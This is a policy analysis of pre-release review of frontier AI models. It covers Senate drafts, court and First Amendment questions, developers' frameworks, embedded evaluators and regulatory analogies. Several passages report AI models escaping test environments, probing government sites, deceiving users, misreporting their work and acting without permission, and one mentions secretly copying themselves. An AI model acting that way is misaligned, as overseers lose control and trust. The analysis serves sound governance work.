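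According to the Cato Institute, verifiers would instead have referred such dangers to the Attorney General under the June draft, the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft's heavier duties applied to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. The emergency power in the July bill has no minimum revenue threshold.

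The Senate negotiators, Cruz, majority leader John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, have published no text. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays Reuters' account from unnamed aides and others close to the talks. Under the proposal it describes, developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophes, and could go to federal court if the government blocked a model. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the negotiators were also considering letting the Commerce Secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps. They disagreed about who should run the tests, and Klobuchar wanted to require developers to work with government experts.

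Senator Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, would go further. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) describes her plan, under which NIST would set measurable standards and no covered model could be released until an independent audit confirmed that it met them. This would work much like a licence, except that an auditor would decide. Without a deadline for the audit, a shortage of auditors could delay a safe model for months.

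### Should the government have to persuade a judge first?

Anthropic's draft would require the government to go to court before it could block a model. Stanciuc reports that the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, meet much the same thresholds for harm as in the FRONTIER Act, and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

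Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the outside evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how a block would hurt the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider how leaving the model available might hurt the public.

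There are good reasons to involve a judge, who can demand evidence, has to let the developer respond, and is harder for the White House to pressure than a cabinet secretary. Anthropic had particular reason to want this after June. But Commerce would need to prepare a detailed case before it could stop anything, and judges rarely know much about AI. "Imminent" is also hard to apply before release, because nobody outside the developer has used the model yet. A judge might accept that a model could help someone build a biological weapon within two years and still find that the danger wasn't imminent.

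The FRONTIER Act also requires an imminent risk, so neither proposal would do much about an ordinary case of weak safeguards. The bill does let the government act before it has proved its case, so the developer bears the loss if the government is wrong. Suppose a developer earns $50 billion a year, a fifth of it from one model. A mistaken ten-day shutdown of that model would cost the developer about $274 million in revenue, but it could start selling the model again afterwards. If the government instead waited ten days for a judge and the developer published dangerous weights in that time, nobody could get them back.

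A better arrangement would let the Secretary stop a model immediately for about ten days, after which the order would expire unless a judge extended it. The FRONTIER Act already separates provisional orders from final ones, so Congress could add this rule without redesigning the bill.

### Binding standards and the state laws

The power to stop a release is of limited use if nobody has decided how safe a model must be. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 19 other organisations wrote to Senate leaders on September 16 asking for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and examination of models before both internal and external deployment. They argued that companies had not been fully open about models escaping control, and that under voluntary transparency, companies choose what to disclose. They didn't say who should be able to stop a release.

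Anthropic's draft gives companies much more freedom. Hashim writes that Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, and that evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI warned that evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The FRONTIER Act deals with this by requiring verifiers to get a licence and show that they are independent of the industry. But Hashim credits Anthropic's draft with better provisions on company security, containment failures and AI that automates AI research.

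The other main dispute is about pre-emption, where a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The Great American AI Act would have, for three years, overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how people use or deploy them. Trahan's office said the safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and state attorneys general would still be able to enforce the new federal standards. Supporters of pre-emption want developers to follow one set of rules. The Cato Institute thought the draft's pre-emption was too short and too narrow to achieve this.

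ARI's president, Brad Carson, told Roll Call that the draft would turn the current minimum for state AI laws into a federal maximum. The September letter's signatories want Congress to set a minimum and let states add to it. Anthropic's draft would restrict states further by stopping their legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Anthropic has said its pre-emption wording was "not precise enough" and that it will rewrite it.

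None of the three state laws lets an official refuse a release, but a federal law that overrides them would take away the states' chance to create that power. That loss matters more if the federal law is weak or can't change. Discussing Anthropic's draft, Nat Purser of the auditing group AVERI similarly argued that a law that overrides the states should at least create federal rules that can evolve. Congress could reasonably replace the states' separate reporting forms with a federal one and still leave states free to respond to dangers the federal law doesn't cover.

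### What happened after September

The Senate talks had stalled by September 29. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, between the November election and the new Congress in January. President Trump's opposition to regulation made agreement harder, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that two other senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, had pressed congressional leaders in mid-September for a vote on their own AI bill.

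There is some evidence that support for compulsory review is growing. On November 19, 26 House members formed a caucus on AI safety, which plans to refine bills and respond quickly to incidents. Seven of them are Republicans, which Wheatley (2026) found surprising given the administration's position, in *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*. In December, Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) called for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. But a caucus can't pass a law, and it is much easier to agree on testing than on giving the government the power to stop a release.

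### Would it be censorship?

A law letting the government stop a release would probably face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, where the government prevents speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government hadn't met its heavy burden of justifying a ban.

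Courts are suspicious of government orders that block publication, but they don't always refuse them. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after others published similar information, so no higher court decided whether the judge was right. The case suggests that the government would have its best chance of stopping a release if the model gave detailed help with weapons of mass destruction.

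The closest precedents are about encryption. In the 1990s, putting strong encryption software on the internet could require an export licence, because foreigners might download it. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish his encryption program. In 1999, two of three appeals judges agreed that his source code, the version people write and read, was speech. They ruled that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint because officials had too much discretion and could delay a decision indefinitely, and applicants couldn't get a proper review in court.

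The appeals court then withdrew that decision so a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its export rules in 2000, and the rehearing never produced a ruling. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that source code is protected speech, but it didn't decide whether the rules were lawful. Earlier, a trial judge had sided with the government in a case brought by the engineer Philip Karn, who could export a book containing encryption code but needed permission to export a disk with the same code. The judge accepted that the rules targeted what the software did, regardless of the ideas it expressed.

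### Are weights and outputs speech?

The Cato Institute argues that AI tools are speech because they represent their developers' views and choices and help users express themselves. This argument has some merit. Developers decide how a model should discuss politics or religion, for example, and in 2024 the Supreme Court treated social media companies' choices about which posts to show as expression. Users also have an interest in receiving information, whoever or whatever wrote it. Researchers learn from published weights, much as cryptographers learned from Bernstein's code.

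On the other hand, nobody can read a model's billions of weights and understand an idea from them. Weights are closer to the machine version of a program than to source code, and the judges who ruled for Bernstein stressed that they weren't treating all software as expressive. Developers also don't choose each reply a model gives, and often can't predict it. In 2025, a federal trial judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, declined at an early stage to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. If a model breaks into a hospital's computers, the government can object to the break-in without objecting to any message.

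Whether the government could stop a release may depend on what it is trying to stop. Banning the publication of weights looks most like the Bernstein case. Suspending a model's ability to attack other computers looks more like ordinary product regulation, while blocking a model for its political answers would almost certainly be the hardest to defend. If a court found that a model was partly speech but that the rule targeted its dangerous functions, it would probably apply intermediate scrutiny. The government would then need an important reason unrelated to suppressing ideas, and couldn't restrict much more speech than necessary.

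Congress can improve the law's chances in court by limiting the standard to specific dangers. Cato warns that compliance costs and aggressive audits could push developers to suppress lawful answers, and suggests content-neutral standards limited to listed catastrophic harms. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk mostly does this. A broader test for "harmful manipulation", like the one in the EU's Code, would be riskier in an American court because persuading people is a normal use of speech.

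### Why a deadline and a judge would help

The Supreme Court has accepted some review before publication. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), it struck down a state's film-licensing system and explained what a lawful one would need. The censor must go to court and prove its case, any restraint before the judge rules must be brief, and the final court decision must come promptly. In a 1971 case about customs officers who seized obscene photographs, the Court allowed the government 14 days to start court proceedings and 60 more to finish them.

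Testing a model takes longer than looking at photographs, so a 30- or 45-day review might survive a court challenge despite exceeding 14 days. A licensing rule with no deadline for a decision would be much harder to defend, because officials could stop a release by never answering. The Court has been more lenient with permit rules that have nothing to do with content, such as those for large events in parks, but it has still wanted clear standards and access to a court.

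There is a strong safety case for making the developer show that a powerful model is acceptable, but if the model is protected speech, the *Freedman* rules might require the government to prove that it is unacceptable. Congress could partly solve this problem by requiring developers to hand over their test results and run any missing tests. The government would then have the evidence it needs, but it would still have to prove its case to a judge, so the developer would win if the evidence remained uncertain.

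Even if models aren't speech, the Fifth Amendment's due process guarantee limits how the government can take away a company's property. In an emergency, officials can sometimes act first and hold a hearing later. But in 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that the government should have shown a Chinese-owned company the unclassified evidence and let it respond before ordering it to sell its American wind farms on security grounds. A developer ordered to withdraw a model could ask for the same protections.

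No court has decided whether a model's weights are protected speech, whether the government can make a developer wait for a safety review, or whether export controls can lawfully shut down a model that runs on the developer's own servers. The safest design under existing cases would give reviewers the model for 30 days and let the release go ahead unless the government filed a case within that time. A judge would then have perhaps two weeks to rule, so even a disputed model would wait no more than about 44 days for a first decision.

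## How does outside review affect developers' own release decisions?

Neither American nor British law requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model, so its executives normally decide. Outside reviewers can tell them things they didn't know, and have sometimes led them to fix flaws before launch. There is much less evidence that reviewers have persuaded a developer to withhold a finished model.

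### Who signs off

A large developer's safety framework lists the dangerous abilities it tests for and the safeguards it requires at each level. Staff test the model during and after training, and may give outsiders a version to test. Senior staff then review the results and recommend whether to release it, and one or more executives decide. At launch the developer usually publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests and safeguards. The card comes out too late to affect the decision directly, but executives make that decision knowing that outsiders will read the card.

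Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area needs sufficient safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. OpenAI has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for its legal duties, such as those under the EU's AI Act.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework work in much the same way. The table uses versions the three companies published in 2025 and early 2026.

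| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who recommends or decides | A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards; top management can reject its advice | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide | An internal governance body must accept the safety case |
| Who oversees them | A committee of the board | The board, and a trust that chooses some of the directors | Company safety councils |
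| What outsiders do | Test abilities or safeguards when OpenAI thinks a release warrants it | Give advice, test some models and review some risk reports | Test some models |
| Can an outsider halt a release? | No | No | No |

Developers can change their own safety rules. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment to stop training if its safeguards weren't good enough, arguing that a pause by one careful company would do little good if less careful rivals carried on. OpenAI's framework lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. In August OpenAI was rewriting the framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. A reviewer who only checks whether a developer follows its own framework has no grounds to object when the developer loosens it.

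Outsiders can't always tell who does the internal assessments. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Partner access, general access and open weights

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, so that they could fix flaws in their software before attackers had a model this good. Anthropic stated in the system card that its scaling policy had not required this limit, so it could apparently have released the model to everyone without breaking its own rules.

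The US government had more influence on later releases. Anthropic probably limited Mythos 5.1 in September more because the government had shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June than because of any test result. OpenAI held back general access to GPT-5.6 because officials asked it to.

An outside finding played a clearer part in the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined an early version and advised Anthropic not to release it or even use it internally, because the model deceived people so often when deception served its goal. Anthropic trained the model further and released a later version. But the company reported that its own tests had found similar behaviour, so it might well have made the same changes without Apollo.

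OpenAI postponed the release of its gpt-oss models to run extra safety tests, because it couldn't recall the weights once they were published. It also fine-tuned a copy to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, as an attacker might. The copy stayed below OpenAI's "High" capability level, and OpenAI published the weights in August 2025. Outside experts commented on the testing method, but OpenAI made the decision to release the models.

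### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking. Given suitable tools, Astra could discover new security flaws and turn them into working attacks on a range of well-defended systems, without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI said this level required stronger safeguards, and it launched GPT-6 Astra the same month. OpenAI can therefore release a model rated "Critical" if its leaders consider the safeguards sufficient.

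OpenAI stopped the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. On September 28 it announced that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", in the words of Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems (quoted in Beaumont, 2026). *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) called this a delay, but *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that OpenAI was dropping the model and would work on the safety of future ones.

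Jain told Zeff that GPT-6.1 was worse than its predecessor in two areas. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe. But it was better at finishing difficult tasks without help, which is what customers would have paid for.

These faults concern how the model behaves, while the "High" and "Critical" levels measure what a model can do. An outside review limited to hacking ability, like the one in Executive Order 14409, could therefore have missed the reason OpenAI gave for stopping the release. In a statement that Mowshowitz quoted, OpenAI had already acknowledged in August that it needed an approach beyond its current framework.

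Outside review does not appear to have changed OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1, since the company's own researchers raised the concerns during internal testing. Outside pressure may have influenced it, however. Three days earlier, OpenAI had paused training of its latest models, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while using government websites. The decision also came the day before AI executives met President Trump at the White House. Nobody outside OpenAI can know whether it would have made the same choice without these events.

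Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the training pause was OpenAI's second in three months. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", which left the judgement to OpenAI. The earlier halt followed the break-in at Hugging Face. Altman explained in August that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", meaning they did not reliably do what their developers intended. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had stopped training Astra for two weeks and was still holding back a larger training run.

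### What the White House accord asks for

The meeting on September 29 produced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, now part of SpaceX. The signatories agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control, described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some at a December 3 meeting with the administration's AI task force, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

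| Layer | What it is for | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and stop it from entering other systems in unintended ways | Announce a roadmap by December 31, 2026; have minimum standards by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | To check that the controls work and that staff fix problems | Form it by December 31, 2026 |
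| External auditor or evaluator | To assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by December 31, 2026 |
| Independent board committee | To receive reports from everyone above and make sure that problems get fixed | Aim to meet by January 31, 2027 |

The first layer covers training as well as deployment, so an auditor could find a problem long before release. An auditor who reports to independent directors can also bring them bad news that the chief executive doesn't want to hear.

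Each company only has to hire its auditor by the end of the year, and Stan notes that there is no deadline for finishing the audits. The minimum standards aren't due until a month after the hiring deadline, so auditors may start before they know which standards to apply. Each company will also write its own standards. Even if an auditor concludes that a company's controls work, a particular model may not be safe enough to release, because the company could carry out every control it promised and still accept too much risk.

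The accord includes no government review of models before release, no requirement to publish the audits, no penalties, and no power for auditors to delay a release. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that President Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, but the accord doesn't create one.

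The lack of published audit findings would be the easiest of these gaps to fix. Without publication, customers and legislators will have to take a company's word for what its auditor found. A short public summary could list the controls the auditor tested, the failures it found and whether the company had fixed them, without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

### When review before public release comes too late

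In several of the 2026 incidents, agents left their test environments and got into other organisations' systems while their developers were still testing them. A review of the finished model couldn't have prevented this. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes this point about the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development than most outside tests.

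Apollo gives three reasons why testing only the final version isn't enough. A model can do serious harm inside the company before release, for example by secretly running copies of itself or interfering with the training of its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, and a reviewer can't learn about these by questioning the model. For example, the reviewer can't find out whether the company monitors every internal use. Finally, a model may recognise a test and behave better than usual.

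In July, a few OpenAI staff using an unreleased model built for long tasks saw failures that the company's existing pre-deployment tests had not captured. According to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, improved the model's alignment and added monitoring of whole tasks, then restored limited access. Outside testers using similar tests would probably have missed the failures too. The case supports releasing a model in steps, even to a developer's own staff. The pause also slowed the company's own work, according to an OpenAI employee quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*.

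Outside tests have often come after staff were using a model widely. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one company reported that its external safety tests finished only after broad internal deployment. Another had finished its outside tests of scheming, hacking and situational awareness before broad internal deployment, but not all of its other outside tests. Suppose staff start using a model 45 days before a reviewer receives it, and the public gets it 60 days after the reviewer does. The reviewer can help protect the public, but staff will have used the model for 45 days without any outside check.

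One proposal is to place evaluators inside the company. In September Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. On November 16 OpenAI named Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI, studying whether models try to undermine human control during training, testing and internal use. Apollo reports in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that OpenAI agreed it may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce has six weeks on site to check how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and other bad behaviour, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

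OpenAI's pilot goes much deeper than a week of queries before launch, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found it much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that it fell short of the promise, but welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI did it voluntarily. Apollo itself warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such work may achieve little if the findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

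In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies asked the Senate to require an outside examination before internal deployment as well as before release. Anthropic did a similar check with its own staff, a 24-hour alignment review before wide internal use of an early version of Mythos Preview. But developers produce new internal versions all the time, and a long wait for each would nearly halt research.

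It would be more practical for outsiders to approve the rules for internal use in advance. They could check that test environments are sealed, that monitoring covers training runs, and that somebody can shut an agent down quickly. A new version would need its own review only if it was much more capable than the last or staff wanted to give it wider permissions. California's law requires developers to report on risks from internal use but doesn't provide for outside checks of this kind.

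### Commercial pressure and responsibility

A developer that delays a model loses sales immediately, while the harm it avoids may never have happened. OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors in late September, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Basu also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Staff can also raise such warnings with an outside reviewer who is able to talk to them privately, and OpenAI's protocols for its embedded assessors cover discussions with employees.

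Safety also takes computing power that a company could sell or use for research. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. A company that accepts this overhead while its rivals don't is at a disadvantage. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies at a meeting with OpenAI's staff, but that getting the rivals to agree could be difficult. A review that applied to every frontier developer would reduce this disadvantage, which is a good argument for making it compulsory.

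Some evidence suggests that developers can resist commercial pressure to release models. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, giving up an October launch, and Altman said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". However, OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, so shelving an improved version cost it much less than having no new model to sell.

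Review could also make a developer less careful, because executives may treat a pass as permission to release and leave the reviewer to find the problems. Suppose a developer catches 80% of serious flaws alone, and a reviewer catches half of those that remain. Together they miss 10%. If the developer relaxes and catches only 60%, they miss 20%, the same share the developer would have missed without review.

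Nobody has measured whether AI developers relax in this way, but they have an incentive to, because they can point to a reviewer's approval when something goes wrong. After the government shut down Fable 5, Anthropic cited the thousands of hours that outsiders had spent testing its safeguards. That was a fair reply to the government, but another company could use the same argument to excuse tests it had skipped.

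UK AISI's refusal to call any model "safe" helps because developers can less easily justify a release by citing its review. Developers should also have to finish their own tests and write down their decision before they see the reviewer's results. The executive who approves a release could then sign a published explanation of what the reviewer found, what the company changed, and why it went ahead despite any remaining objections.

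## What do drug approval and other pre-market rules teach?

OpenAI could decide for itself that GPT-6.1 Astra wasn't good enough to release. A company with a new drug or airliner needs a regulator's approval before selling it. Sellers of some other products only have to notify the authorities and wait, or get a certificate from a private inspector. These systems are decades old, and AI regulators can learn from their failures as well as their successes.

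### Drugs: bigger trials at each stage

An American drug company usually meets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it tests a new drug on people, to find out what evidence the agency will want. It then submits its laboratory and animal results and waits 30 days, during which the agency can forbid the trial. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) gives typical sizes for the three phases that follow:

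- Phase 1 has fewer than 100 participants, lasts several months and looks for a safe dose.
- Phase 2 has up to several hundred patients, lasts up to two years and tests whether the drug works and what side effects it has.
- Phase 3 has up to 3,000 volunteers and lasts one to four years, which gives less common side effects more chance to appear.

The FDA then takes 6 to 10 months to review the results, according to *Certified Safe*. The company has to prove that the drug is safe and effective for a stated use. It needs further approval to market the drug for another disease, although doctors can generally prescribe it for that disease without the approval.

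Under a 1938 law, the FDA had 60 days to object to a new drug, and the company could sell it if the agency didn't. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, received an application for the sedative thalidomide. She kept finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time, until doctors abroad connected the drug with severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress extended the review to 180 days, required proof that drugs work, and required the FDA's approval before a new drug could be sold. An AI reviewer with a 30-day limit would also need a way to suspend that limit when a developer's evidence is incomplete.

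Two other features would suit AI models. The number of people exposed to a drug grows only as the evidence does, and an AI developer can similarly start by giving a few partners access to a model. For medical software, the FDA accepts "predetermined change control plans", in which a company describes planned updates. The company can then make those updates without new approval, but it still needs approval for a new use. An AI developer could likewise agree to rerun certain hacking tests after each monthly update, and return to the reviewer only if the score rose above a set level.

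### Aircraft: what Boeing didn't tell the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new airliner design before airlines can fly passengers in it. The agency and the manufacturer first agree on a list of requirements for the design, called the "certification basis", and on how to show that the design meets each one. The FAA adds special conditions for new features that its rules don't cover. It has no fixed deadline, but an application for a large airliner normally lapses after five years, which stops a slow manufacturer from relying on outdated rules.

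The FAA can't check everything itself, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees approve work on the agency's behalf. These employees know the aircraft best, but they have a conflict of interest because the manufacturer pays their salaries.

This arrangement failed with the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down automatically based on readings from a single sensor. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development, but key FAA officials didn't know about the change, and the agency had left much of the safety assessment to Boeing. The pilots' manual didn't explain MCAS. False sensor readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people. The FAA grounded the plane for 20 months. In 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems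 and required the FAA to approve the individual employees who do delegated work.

Reviewers of AI models will probably also have to delegate to developers, who employ most of the experts. But a developer shouldn't be able to decide alone that a change is too small to report. If it gives a model new tools or permissions during a review, it should have to tell the reviewer.

*Certified Safe*, which uses aircraft certification as its main model for AI, says that American commercial aviation had only two deaths from 2010 to 2024. That figure leaves out the people killed in the 737 MAX crashes, who were flying with Indonesian and Ethiopian airlines in planes the FAA had certified. An American AI reviewer could make the same mistake if it counted only harm in the United States.

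### Mergers and chemicals: notify, then wait

Companies planning a large merger in the United States must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, and usually wait 30 days. If the agencies ask for more information, the companies must wait until 30 days after they have supplied it, so responding slowly delays only their own merger. They can then merge unless the government, which has the burden of proof, persuades a court to stop them. A buyer can give the agencies another 30 days by withdrawing its notice and refiling it, which it can do once without a new fee.

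This is very close to the safest design under the First Amendment, which is a fixed review followed by a court case if the government objects. It would also deal with developers that submit incomplete test results.

The rules for new chemicals show that a notification requirement can produce little safety information. A manufacturer must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it starts producing a new chemical. Until 2016 it could go ahead if the agency did nothing, and it didn't have to run any safety tests in advance. The EPA estimated that only about 15% of the notices included health or safety test data. Congress changed the law in 2016 so that the agency must reach a decision on every new chemical before production begins. An AI notification law should therefore list the test results that a developer has to submit, or many notices will contain little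 of use.

### Private inspectors in the European Union

Manufacturers can declare for themselves that many ordinary products meet EU law. For riskier ones, such as heart implants, they need a certificate from a "notified body", usually a private company that a national authority has approved. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body. The body has no general deadline, and certifying a medical device often takes more than a year.

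For years the German assessor TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse, a French company that was secretly filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. The assessor announced its visits in advance, so the company had time to hide the evidence. EU law now requires surprise inspections of implant manufacturers at least once every five years. AI auditors could use the same power to check test logs or see how staff are using an unreleased model.

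The EU also had too few assessors, called notified bodies, for medical devices. Partly for that reason, in 2023 it gave makers of older devices several more years to obtain new certificates. Illinois, which will require annual AI audits, could also have too few auditors.

| Regime | Time limit | Who has to prove what | If the authority does nothing | Worth copying for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drugs | 30 days before human trials; 6 to 10 months for the final review | The company: the drug is safe and effective for a stated use | Trials can start, but sales can't | Exposure that grows with the evidence; agreed plans for updates |
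| US aircraft | None for the FAA; large-airliner applications lapse after five years | The manufacturer: the design meets every listed requirement | Airlines can't fly it | A list of requirements with a test for each |
| US mergers | 30 days, then another 30 after the companies supply any extra information | The government: the merger would probably harm competition | The merger goes ahead | A clock that waits for missing evidence |
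| US chemicals | 90 days, which the EPA can extend to 180 | The EPA must make a finding on risk, and can demand tests | Production can't start | Early notice, but with required test data |
| EU medical devices with notified bodies | None in general | The manufacturer: the product meets EU requirements | No certificate, so no sale | Licensed assessors and surprise inspections |

### Carpenter and Ezell on why AI fits poorly

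*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines whether drug-style approval would work for frontier models. It defines approval regulation as a system in which a regulator makes a firm test a product before taking a further step, such as selling it, and then uses the test data to decide whether the firm can take all or part of that step. President Biden's executive order doesn't meet this definition, because it made developers report test results but gave nobody a veto. Neither does a licence that requires only a form and a fee.

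In drug approval, the company's experiments and the agency's decision reinforce each other. The agency usually wants more evidence than the company would have collected on its own, so the company tests more. The company also wants to keep the agency's trust because it expects to submit later products. Most of the cost comes from the experiments rather than the agency's decision.

Carpenter and Ezell then go through what this system relies on and find that AI lacks much of it.

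Drug regulators review a molecule that stays the same, but a model keeps changing after release, and there is no accepted measure of when it has become a different product. These changes also make evidence hard to combine. Doctors can pool the experiences of thousands of patients who took the same drug, while a thousand companies may each be using a different variant of a model. Approval might also have to begin before training, because thieves can steal an unreleased model, whereas a failed drug can be stored safely. The break-ins during testing in 2026 strengthen this argument.

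The regulator also has to know whom it is regulating. Drug companies are easy to find and have departments that deal with the FDA. High costs keep the number of frontier developers small for now, but cheaper training could change that. Companies that build products on a model may alter its risks without the expertise or access to test it properly.

Carpenter and Ezell consider the uncertainty about AI's harms especially serious. Drugs often damage the liver, and researchers have good ways to measure how often. With AI, a reviewer may be able to list possible disasters but not estimate their probabilities, a situation economists call Knightian uncertainty. There may also be disasters that nobody has thought of. Red-teaming can miss these, just as financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis didn't include a large enough fall in house prices. But Carpenter and Ezell also warn against choosing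 the strictest rule just because someone can imagine AI ending the world.

Drug trials are hard to hide because they involve hospitals, patients and public registers, whereas AI developers can test models on their own computers and keep the results to themselves. Even the FDA has trouble making companies keep their promises. Companies agreed to 85 follow-up studies of drugs approved in 2008, but five years later had fulfilled only 26 of those commitments.

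Finally, a country that refuses a dangerous drug mostly protects its own patients, but criminals can use a model from one country to attack another. Shared minimum rules therefore matter more for AI than for drugs. Carpenter and Ezell hoped that the huge amount of computing power frontier models require would help governments notice secret training. That now looks less promising because better training methods are reducing the amount needed.

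### When could a version work?

Carpenter and Ezell don't think these problems are permanent. Approval would become more practical with a workable definition of a new model, standard tests for known dangers, a small number of visible developers, a way to detect hidden training, and similar rules in other countries. They suggest learning from lighter rules first, such as registration and incident reports. Carpenter also argued in an earlier draft, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024), that AI rules may be easier to reverse than rules in other fields, which would make them less risky to try.

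Drug regulation developed gradually. A 1906 law let the American government inspect drugs and remove them from sale, but the government gained the power to block most drugs before they went on sale only in 1938. European rules were weaker for a long time, then moved towards the American ones, so competition between countries doesn't always drive standards down.

The drawback, which Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge, is that people may not recover from the worst AI disasters in time to learn from them. The American drug laws took 56 years to reach their 1962 form, and Congress acted in 1938 and 1962 only after many people had been hurt. Frontier models improve far too quickly for lawmakers to take that long, so a light AI law should specify from the start which test results or incidents would trigger stricter rules.

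### Where should the approval gate be?

The Ada Lovelace Institute is more optimistic. It thinks general-purpose models are at least as complex and novel as the riskiest medical devices, and recommends a compulsory approval gate for the model itself and another for products in critical areas. The requirements could start light and get stricter as the regulator learned. The institute's main reason is that by the time somebody builds a product on a model, the model's dangers may already have spread to many other products.

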